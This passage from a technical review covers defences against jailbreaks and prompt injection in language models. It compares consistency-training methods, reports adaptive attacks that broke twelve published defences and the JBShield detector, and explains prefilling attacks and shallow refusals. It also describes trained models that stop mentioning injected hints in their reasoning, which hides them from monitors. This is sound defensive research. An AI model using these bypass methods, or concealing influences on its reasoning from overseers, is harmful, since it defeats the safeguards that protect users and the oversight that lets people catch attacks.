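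| Model | Original | ACT | BCT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

BCT made the newer models far more robust than ACT did, but it also made Gemini answer fewer harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT, compared with 95.2% with ACT and 63.8% with DPO. The team had left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to training to prevent this. Using BCT and ACT together on Gemini gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

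Irpan and colleagues also expected fresh replies from the model itself to work better than a fixed dataset, which can teach outdated rules or the habits of a weaker model. Their sycophancy experiments support this. Training Gemini on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%. On jailbreaks, however, replies from the previous generation of models sometimes worked better than fresh ones and sometimes worse.

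BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for plain and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the replies became more alike. ACT kept the activations close but hardly lowered the BCT loss.

### Reasoning models under adaptive attack

All these jailbreaks were static, and Gemini ran with its reasoning switched off. For a reasoning model, BCT must train the model to imitate an entire chain of thought, which can be thousands of tokens long, while ACT still applies to the few tokens before the reasoning starts. Shah and colleagues compared the methods on five reasoning models, using about 100 training pairs for jailbreaks and 500 for prompt injections, plus harmless prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour.

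They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each jailbreak and eight at each injection. An injection succeeded if the model began its reply with a word the attacker had chosen. Against every undefended model, these attackers succeeded in at least 88% of test cases. The table shows attack success rates after training.

| Model | Adaptive jailbreaks: ACT | BCT | Static injections: ACT | BCT | Adaptive injections: ACT | BCT |
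|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14% | 36% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1% | 1% | 29.6% | 4.4% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 15% | 16.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 33% | 57% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

ACT did at least as well as BCT against adaptive jailbreaks on every model. Prompt injection was much harder for both methods to defend against. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, BCT did far better than ACT on the static benchmark but worse when the attacker could adapt. BCT may have learned to recognise the common injection formats, several of which resemble its training examples, without learning to ignore injected instructions in general.

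Even so, ACT's lead on GPT-OSS-20B is less useful than it looks. The ACT model resisted all eight injections on 63% of the examples, but it ignored the injection and completed the user's task in at least one attempt on only 39.8%. So on at least 23% of examples, it was never hijacked but never completed the task either. The BCT model completed the task at least once on 68.5%. A small language model judged whether the task was complete, so these figures are approximate.

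The static results for Gemma-4 were misleading, because both methods stopped nearly every injection in the fixed set but almost none from the adaptive attacker. On Phi-4, BCT resisted adaptive injections slightly better than ACT, but accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7% after BCT, compared with 66.8% after ACT. Jailbreak training with ACT, however, lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for BCT.

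ACT beat BCT here but lost to it on Gemma and Gemini, and the cause is unclear. Reasoning may be the cause, but the amount of data also differed. Irpan and colleagues had roughly ten times as many jailbreak pairs, and BCT may need that many. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to reduce sycophancy significantly.

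*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) adds some support for ACT. Averaged over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, matching the model's attention patterns gave the largest gains against jailbreaks, but ACT's gains were within the margin of error of these. The paper also reports a very different result for BCT on Gemma 3 27B, where the ClearHarm success rate was 49% before training on jailbreaks and 51% after.

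### When someone else supplies the reasoning

Shah and colleagues suspected that BCT makes a safe answer depend on safe reasoning. To test this, they took jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model, copied its compliant reasoning into the defended models and let them write only the final answer. In all five model families, the ACT models refused at least 98% of the time. Most of the BCT models followed the supplied reasoning and complied.

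They tested Qwen3-8B further. When they left the compliant reasoning unfinished, the ACT model continued it for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and refused 95% of the time. When they also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, it refused all 82 requests. With ACT, the refusal seems to be set before the reasoning begins, which protects the model from attacks that corrupt the reasoning.

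Much of this protection lies along a single direction in the activations, at least in the two Qwen models. Adding the average change ACT makes to the activations to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse every jailbreak, though it also refused 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the same change from the ACT model cut its refusal rate to about 1%. The effect was only partial on the other three models. Anyone with the weights of the Qwen models could therefore undo the training, much as Arditi and colleagues removed ordinary refusals.

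Gautam and colleagues trained models on prefilling attacks. BCT reduced the attacks' added success to zero, while ACT and the other activation methods were unusable. This differs from the reasoning test, probably because the prompts in each training pair were identical until the supplied opening began. Activations at those tokens would already match, so ACT would have nothing to learn from. A model trained with ACT on jailbreaks can resist a supplied opening, but ACT can't teach a model to do so from pairs that differ only in the reply.

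### Training on the model's own replies

BCT generates its target replies once, before training. The model practises continuing good replies, but gets no practice at correcting the bad ones it would write itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change this. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the current model replies to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees the plain prompt scores each token of that reply. With $y$ drawn from $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})$, the score is

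$$\delta_t = \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde{x},y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training makes tokens with a positive score less likely and tokens with a negative score more likely. Suppose the model gives an agreeable opening word a probability of 0.60 after the jailbreak, while the frozen copy gives it 0.01. The score is $\log(0.60/0.01) = 4.1$, so training makes that word less likely. If the model gives a word that begins a refusal a probability of 0.10 and the frozen copy gives it 0.80, the score is $-2.1$ and the word becomes more likely. Averaged over the model's replies, the score is the same comparison that adversarial self-distillation makes.

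Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested against an adaptive attacker much like the one in the ACT experiments. The table also shows accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics test.

| Model | Attack success: BCT | OPCT | Mathematics: original | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.9% | 0.0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
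| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

The methods performed almost equally well against static jailbreaks, which succeeded at most 4.1% of the time, so OPCT had an advantage only when the attacker adapted. BCT's perfect score on GPT-OSS-20B means little, because the model had lost most of its abilities. This collapse is probably specific to the training run, because Shah and colleagues' BCT version of the same model lost only 2.4 points on MMLU after jailbreak training. OPCT also weakened Qwen3-8B, which lost more than 20 points in mathematics and 19 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with ACT, DPO or RLHF.

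The same idea has worked well against prompt injection. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lets the frozen copy read the document without the injection. Scoring each token helps when a reply does the user's task and then also obeys the injection, because training can discourage just the sentence that obeys it. DPO, which SecAlign uses, judges the reply as a whole. On Qwen3.6-27B, an attacker trained against each defence and allowed ten attempts succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD and 94.0% against SecAlign's successor. Average scores on ordinary tasks stayed at 88.1%. SecOPD also carried over to tool-use tasks, which its training did not include, but it was only slightly better there than SecAlign's successor (4.7% and 5.5%). The attacks in that test were static.

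A model that ignores everything in a tool's output would also be less useful. *RAISED* (2026) describes a similar method that includes training tasks where the model must act on legitimate guidance from a tool. This method was at least as robust as SecAlign++, an improved form of SecAlign, and kept more of the model's usefulness.

Training a model to copy its behaviour from a clean prompt can make it less likely to mention an injection or hint in its reasoning. Peng and colleagues note that their model's reasoning never mentions the injection, which could make attacks harder to detect for anyone who monitors that reasoning. Imran and colleagues found a worse form of this with BCT, where the trained models mentioned a user's hint much less often than before in cases where it still changed their answer. Their alternative rewards a model only for choosing the hinted answer as rarely as it would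 without the hint, and places no constraint on its reasoning. It reduced sycophancy on unfamiliar kinds of hint at least as much as BCT and mostly preserved mentions of the hint, but they did not test it on jailbreaks.

### Only refusals the model already makes

Consistency training can only extend refusals that the model already gives to plain requests. Even if the model learns to treat every disguised request exactly like the plain one, a model that complies with the plain request 1% of the time will comply with the disguised one 1% of the time too, so an attacker who can keep retrying will probably still succeed. If the model always complies with the plain request, the training teaches it to comply however the request is worded. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by discarding pairs where the original model's response to the plain request was unsafe.

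In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually made models less prone to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, but all seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens bad behaviour that varies with the prompt's wording and reinforces bad behaviour that is already stable.

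The choice of pairs matters for the same reason. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The training worked, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure when it should have refused. Some attacks offer no suitable pair. If an attacker splits a harmful project into questions that are each harmless alone, the model has no refusal of the plain question to copy.

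## The view that no training method withstands a determined attacker

After activation consistency training, Gemma-4 resisted virtually every injection in a fixed set but almost none from an attacker that could adapt. Sceptics think most reported gains in robustness would shrink in the same way under serious attack. Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the fullest case for this view:

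1. A defence has to hold against the strongest attacker it will face.
2. The attacker moves second. A developer has to settle on a defence and release it, and the attacker can then study it for weak points. Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works.
3. Most published tests include no such attacker. Researchers use static attacks, or run a general-purpose search such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence.
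4. A low attack success rate in such a test is therefore poor evidence of robustness in use.

The first two premises are standard in computer security. The third was a fair description of the field in 2025 and still fits many SFT and DPO results, though some 2026 studies trained a new attacker against each defence. The conclusion is about the quality of the evidence, so it is weaker than the claim that no training method can work. Sceptics base that stronger claim on a long record of broken defences and on mathematical arguments.

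### The precedent of image classifiers

The earliest evidence comes from image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers regularly broke defences published at top conferences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures failed because classifiers learned to resist only those alterations. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for the worst alteration inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of alteration that the search covered.

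This history suggests that adversarial training and self-play work better than training on stored attacks. With images, though, researchers could define the permitted alterations exactly, for instance by capping how far each pixel could change. No such rule covers all the ways to reword a request, so any search for attacks will miss some.

Robustness is also harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. Algorithms that need little compute break image classifiers far more effectively than people do. Against language models, the automated attack GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise one 20-token suffix, and skilled people have often done better without it. A language model can therefore pass an automated test only because the attack was weak.

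### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences. One method used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that could see the defended system's replies. Another used a language model to repeatedly revise the most promising attacks from a pool. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table gives the highest success rates they reported for the automated attacks.

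| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
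| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For Meta SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on a static benchmark of tool-using tasks. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

Only three of the 12 defences train the model itself. Nasr and colleagues class all three as training against existing attacks, so their failure is consistent with the history of image classifiers. But that label fits circuit breakers poorly, because that method trains on harmful replies and was supposed to work against any attack. Its failure on every HarmBench behaviour tested is the strongest evidence here against the idea that developers can avoid searching for attacks. The results from human attackers are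 less relevant to training, because they cover only prompt injection and the detailed figures are for five defences that don't change the model's weights.

Strong attacks can also exploit errors in the judge. Against circuit breakers, the attacking model's reward included the score from HarmBench's classifier, so the model could raise its reward either by obtaining harmful text or by fooling the classifier. Against StruQ, where success meant making the target model print a chosen phrase, repetition alone raised the attacker's score. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

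### A detector broken and rebuilt

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, show how much small adjustments can strengthen an attack. JBShield is a run-time detector that reads a model's activations without retraining the model. It looks for separate signals of harmful content and of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for GCG-based attacks on Llama-3-8B, including attacks meant to weaken the harmful-content signal.

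An attack by Derya and Sunar that only suppressed refusal succeeded against JBShield at most 6.1% of the time. A version that also targeted the harmful-content signal succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, with a high of 53.4%. The jailbreak signal stayed strong on every attack prompt, but JBShield needed both signals to raise an alarm. When JBShield was recalibrated with different amounts of data, the attack still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time.

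They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, $f(x)$. If $\mu$ is the average list for a set of harmless prompts and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary and how they move together, the distance of a new prompt from that set is

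$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}.$$

Suppose the numbers vary independently, and a prompt is 2 standard deviations from the average on one number, 1.5 on another and average on the rest. Its distance is $\sqrt{4 + 2.25} = 2.5$. RTV also calculates the distance from a set of plain harmful prompts, and flags a prompt only if it is far from both sets. RTV doesn't flag a plain harmful prompt, because the model should refuse it anyway. The median distance to the nearer set was 2.7 for ordinary prompts of either kind and 7.1 for the prompts used against JBShield.

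RTV caught all 164 of those prompts. When Derya and Sunar designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV, the best succeeded 7% of the time. The worst case is unlikely to be as low as 7%, because RTV flagged only 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, even though neither attack was designed to evade it. Derya and Sunar also designed RTV itself, and they tested the defence and the attacks on a single model.

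### Filters as an alternative to training

A developer who can't trust training can check inputs or outputs with separate software. The four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested look for injections in the text a model receives. At least three are small language models trained to recognise attacks, and they were vulnerable to the same kind of search as the models they protect. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

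In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access code, in a model's system prompt and had an attacking model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Each defence that worked through the prompt or screened the input eventually let secrets leak, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. A simpler filter, which blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts, including runs that combined it with other defences.

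That perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the filter checked for much the same text as the scoring program, which counted a leak when a reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or seven consecutive words of the system prompt. Both could miss a secret that the model paraphrased or encoded. The task was also unusually easy to filter, because the developer knew the exact strings to block, whereas no one has a complete list of the ways to explain how to make a weapon. The study tested no training method, and most of its authors work for a company that sells this kind of testing.

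One of its less prominent results is more favourable to layered defences. With all the defences in place except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but no leak scored above 0.10. Since each secret was worth 0.30, none of those replies contained a secret word for word. The study also gives a good reason to run long tests, because a defence that repeated the security rules at both ends of the prompt leaked only harmless fragments in the first 25 rounds but had leaked secrets by round 277.

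### The Resilience Gap

The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 uses stored attacks, which makes it the kind of test that sceptics distrust. Its main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the fall in the share of acceptable replies when attacks are added:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

where NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of replies that meet the benchmark's safety standard. Over all eight models, the gap was 7.57 percentage points.

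Both conditions use the same requests, so the gap separates the effect of the attacks from a model's ordinary tendency to give unsafe replies. The gap can mislead on its own, because a model whose unsafe replies rise from 2% to 12% has a gap of 10 points, while one that goes from 30% to 35% has a gap of only 5 but is much less safe. Maple and colleagues found the widest gap for violent crime, where unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. For sexual content the gap was negative, as the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

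Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, had negative gaps overall. They may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may have misread some replies. The models may also have recognised the format of a known jailbreak and refused whatever it contained. In that case they would refuse harmless requests in the same format, and a new format might still work. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

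Judge errors make the gap harder still to interpret. On replies that people had labelled, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because they would give an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every reply were safe, and the measured rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judge was probably more accurate on the full benchmark because it contained more plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Nobody can correct the gap for judge error without knowing how much more accurate the judge was.

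MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but the attacks do not adapt to the model being tested, so a model with a small gap could still fail against an attacker who studies it.

### Whether some prompt must always work

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring back any behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove. They argue that the problem is more fundamental than weak testing.

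They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part. If $P(s)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $s$, then

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial weight of the bad part. After the model reads a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the bad part a new weight:

$$w(s) = \frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s)}.$$

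Suppose that $\alpha$ is one in a million, and that each sentence of the prompt is 100 times more likely under the bad part than under the good part. Three such sentences multiply the bad part's odds by a million, which raises its weight to about 50%, and a fourth raises it to 99%.

The theorem makes this precise. Each text has a behaviour score from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good), and the bad part's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. Let $\beta$ be a lower bound on how much a sentence drawn from the bad part favours that part on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Then some prompt of about

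$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. In the example, $\beta = \log 100 = 4.6$, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives 3.8, or four sentences. Making the bad part another million times rarer would add only three sentences.

Wolf and colleagues also tested the idea on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a copy to show an undesirable trait and used it to write the prompts. The chat model began to show the trait after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. The traits tested were matters of personality and opinion, such as disagreeableness, rather than the dangerous help that safety training targets most heavily.

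The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, and a nonzero probability of harmful output is not enough by itself. If a model ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, no prompt can raise that rate. The theorem does not apply to this model because the chance of $n$ harmful sentences in a row is $0.01^n$, which shrinks towards zero, so the model contains no always-harmful part with a fixed nonzero weight.

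Training may change how real models respond to prompts. The theorem assumes that a model treats hostile text as evidence about what kind of text should follow, much as a model fresh from pretraining would when continuing a document. Training a model to discount instructions in a web page, or to treat a disguised request like a plain one, is an attempt to stop hostile text from having that effect. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is one possible model of behaviour and leave more realistic versions to later work. They also prove that in a conversation the attacker may need to write more, because the model's refusals add weight to the well-behaved part of the mixture.

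Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only whether a prompt exists and how long it needs to be. The attacker must still find it without direct access to the bad part, and one bad sentence is much less than a page of accurate instructions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) gives a second formal argument that an attacker of limited strength can probably jailbreak a model, unless the model's replies to a harmful request are concentrated in an extremely safe region. Because of that exception, training might still make a model safe enough against a given attacker.

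### What an attack costs

Defenders of training can accept much of this and still argue that a defence is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if an expert can break it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not study how hard each defence was to break, so a 96% success rate does not show that the defence was useless against a weaker attacker. They reply that a defence should not count as secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on rented hardware.

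An attacker may need far more search steps to break one defense than another. The attack on JBShield took an average of 39.6 steps per prompt and worked about half the time, or roughly 74 steps per success. The best attack on RTV took 514.5 steps and worked 7% of the time, or about 7,350 steps per success, about 100 times as many.

The human competition also provides some noisy evidence about how much effort defenses add for attackers. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it, or about 9 submissions per success compared with 250. But on another task, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A filter that only blocks text should not make attacks easier, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how they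 approached each challenge. Such differences could also account for part of MELON's apparent benefit.

Cost matters most when a provider can stop someone who keeps trying. Suppose that a provider closes an account after any failed attack with a probability of 5%, and the user continues until they succeed or lose the account. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of eventual success is

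$$\frac{p}{p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

This is 71% for $p = 11.1\%$ and 7% for $p = 0.4\%$. A defence that a patient attacker would certainly break can therefore still prevent most harm on a monitored service. It prevents much less harm on an open-weight model, which anyone can attack in private, and little once someone publishes a prompt that works for everybody.

Another reply is that the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested did not cover the ideas behind distributional adversarial training, large-scale self-play, fail-closed alignment and on-policy consistency training. These newer methods have generally resisted adaptive attackers better. However, distributional adversarial training still had a worst case of 47% on Llama-3-8B in one retest, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with the same attacker that had supplied its training data. The results are evidence against the claim that adaptive attackers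 always defeat training, but none of the methods has yet been tested against the range of attackers that broke the earlier defences.

### What a convincing test would contain

A good test uses a realistic attacker whose access, knowledge and budget the researchers state in advance. The attacker should know how the defence works and be able to adapt the search objective to it. Adapting the objective raised the attack success rate against JBShield, for example, from 6.1% to 53.4%. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the same information and advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand.

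Each kind of attack misses some weaknesses, so researchers should test with several. They should report the worst-case attack success rate and show how it rises with the number of attempts. If it is still rising when testing stops, the final figure is a lower bound. Researchers should also run the same attacks on the undefended model. If the attacks fail there too, a low success rate against the defence is little evidence that it works.

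The number of requests limits what a perfect score can establish. If an attack fails on all 100 requests in a random sample, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail on all 100 about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). People should read the replies that the judge marks as successes and a sample of those it marks as failures. Researchers also need to test harmless requests, including some in the formats that attackers use, to detect whether a model has learned to refuse the format.

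Passing such a test would not prove a model robust, since someone may later find a better attack. Developers can make that discovery more likely by releasing the defended model, or at least giving access to it, so that people with no stake in the result can try to break it.

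## Whether training changes the model deeply or teaches surface patterns

A low attack success rate does not show why a model refused. The model may have detected the harm in a request, or it may only have matched a familiar format. Researchers call training "deep" when it does more than match formats, but they use the word for four different properties:

- **Persistence:** the model can still break off and refuse after its reply has begun badly.
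- **Redundancy:** refusal does not depend on a single internal feature.
- **Transfer:** the model refuses harmful requests in wordings, languages and kinds of attack that its training did not include.
- **Sensitivity to harm:** the model responds to what a request would lead to and not to its style, so it answers a harmless request that looks like an attack.

A model can have one of these without the others. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to break off harmful replies. When given the first 100 tokens of a harmful reply, the model refused about 90% of the time. But AutoDAN, which rewrites the request, succeeded against it 94% of the time, compared with 92% against the original model. The training had given the model persistence but no transfer to reworded requests. By contrast, the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B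 still refused after ten internal directions were removed, but seldom refused after prefilling.

### Safety in the first few tokens

The idea that safety training is shallow comes mainly from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which have had no safety training. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

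Those opening words strongly affect whether a reply is harmful. The base version of Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started the model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base version, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

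To find out whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer $y^h$ to each instruction $x$ and fed the same text to both versions of a model. At each token $k$ they measured

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y^h_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y^h_{<k})\big),$$

which is how far the chat model's prediction of the next token differs from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model therefore continues it much as the base model would.

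Neither SFT nor RLHF gives a model much practice at recovering after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies for SFT do not write refusals that start with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model learns from its own replies, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

A simple example shows why this is fragile. Suppose that model A starts a harmful reply with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.95. Model B starts one with probability 0.05, but at each of the next 20 tokens it has a 20% chance of breaking off. Their chances of giving a complete harmful reply to a plain request are

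$$0.001\times0.95 = 0.00095 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times0.8^{20} = 0.0006.$$

Both look safe in an ordinary test. If an attacker can force the first token, A's chance of finishing a harmful response rises to 95%, while B's rises to only 1.2%. B's protection weakens if the attacker supplies ten more tokens, because only ten chances to break off remain. Its chance of finishing then rises to $0.8^{10}$, or 11%.

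### Training on replies that begin badly

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on replies that begin badly and then recover. Each of 256 examples has a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $y^h$ and a refusal $y^s$. Training minimises

$$-\,0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^s\mid x,y^h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is an ordinary request and $y$ is the original model's answer to it. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which gives normal refusal training. The other half of the time $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100, and the model has to refuse after that many tokens of the harmful reply. DOOR and DeepRefusal later used the same idea.

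The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack in the last row only varies the settings that control how software picks each token.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The gap between the trained model and the base model also widened at later tokens, as intended, and the quality of ordinary answers fell only slightly. The training helped least against GCG, the only one of these attacks that changes the prompt. GCG still succeeded half as often as before, which suggests that shallow training is only part of the problem.

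Attacks that retrain the model also support the diagnosis. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens most heavily, the rate after a full training run on harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

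### Why training favours the opening

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the pattern to how models learn. SFT pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it gives a word late in the refusal a probability of 0.95, because the earlier words make it obvious, the push is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general result for both SFT and DPO, assuming the base model is almost certain of every late token.

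Real models are less certain than that. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5. At that level, the push from training is still about half its maximum, so the theory explains why training favours the opening but not why it would barely change later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, a 2025 paper that extends the argument to RLHF, adds that early tokens also affect every prediction after them and so receive more of the training signal.

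Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage could turn a reply harmful even after the model had been refusing for many tokens, so a longer refusal is not enough to make the refusal persist. They therefore train the model to recover at any point in the reply, using the most damaging of several randomly placed passages. To exploit this weakness directly, an attacker needs control of the model's reply, which anyone running an open-weight model has but most users of a commercial chatbot do not.

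### A harm signal late in the reply

The protection from recovery training weakens further into a response, much as model B's does. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested models with harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens, compared with 100 in Qi and colleagues' training. After 500 tokens, the recovery-trained Gemma model refused between 47% and 61% of requests on four test sets, while the original Gemma model almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

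The team found that models still carry usable information about harm deep into a harmful reply. Chat software uses special tokens to mark the start of the model's turn, and refusal training places refusals right after these tokens. When the team inserted them in the middle of a harmful reply, the model often stopped and refused. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

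A second version of Any-Depth Alignment passes the activations at the inserted tokens to a linear classifier instead of waiting for the model to refuse. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations and stops the reply if the sum is too high. It was over 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations. On the Gemma model, it caught at least 99.7% of harmful replies at 500 tokens and cut the average success rate of four prompt attacks from over 50% to 2%. A classifier that used activations at the last ordinary token was less accurate.

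These results suggest that ordinary safety training teaches a model to act on its information about harm mainly at the start of its turn. The information also survives further training better than the refusals do. The recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, while the classifier still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps.

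However, like TERM, Any-Depth Alignment is a run-time safeguard that anyone running the model can switch off. An attacker might also learn to mislead the classifier, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield.

### Making the decision early and explicit

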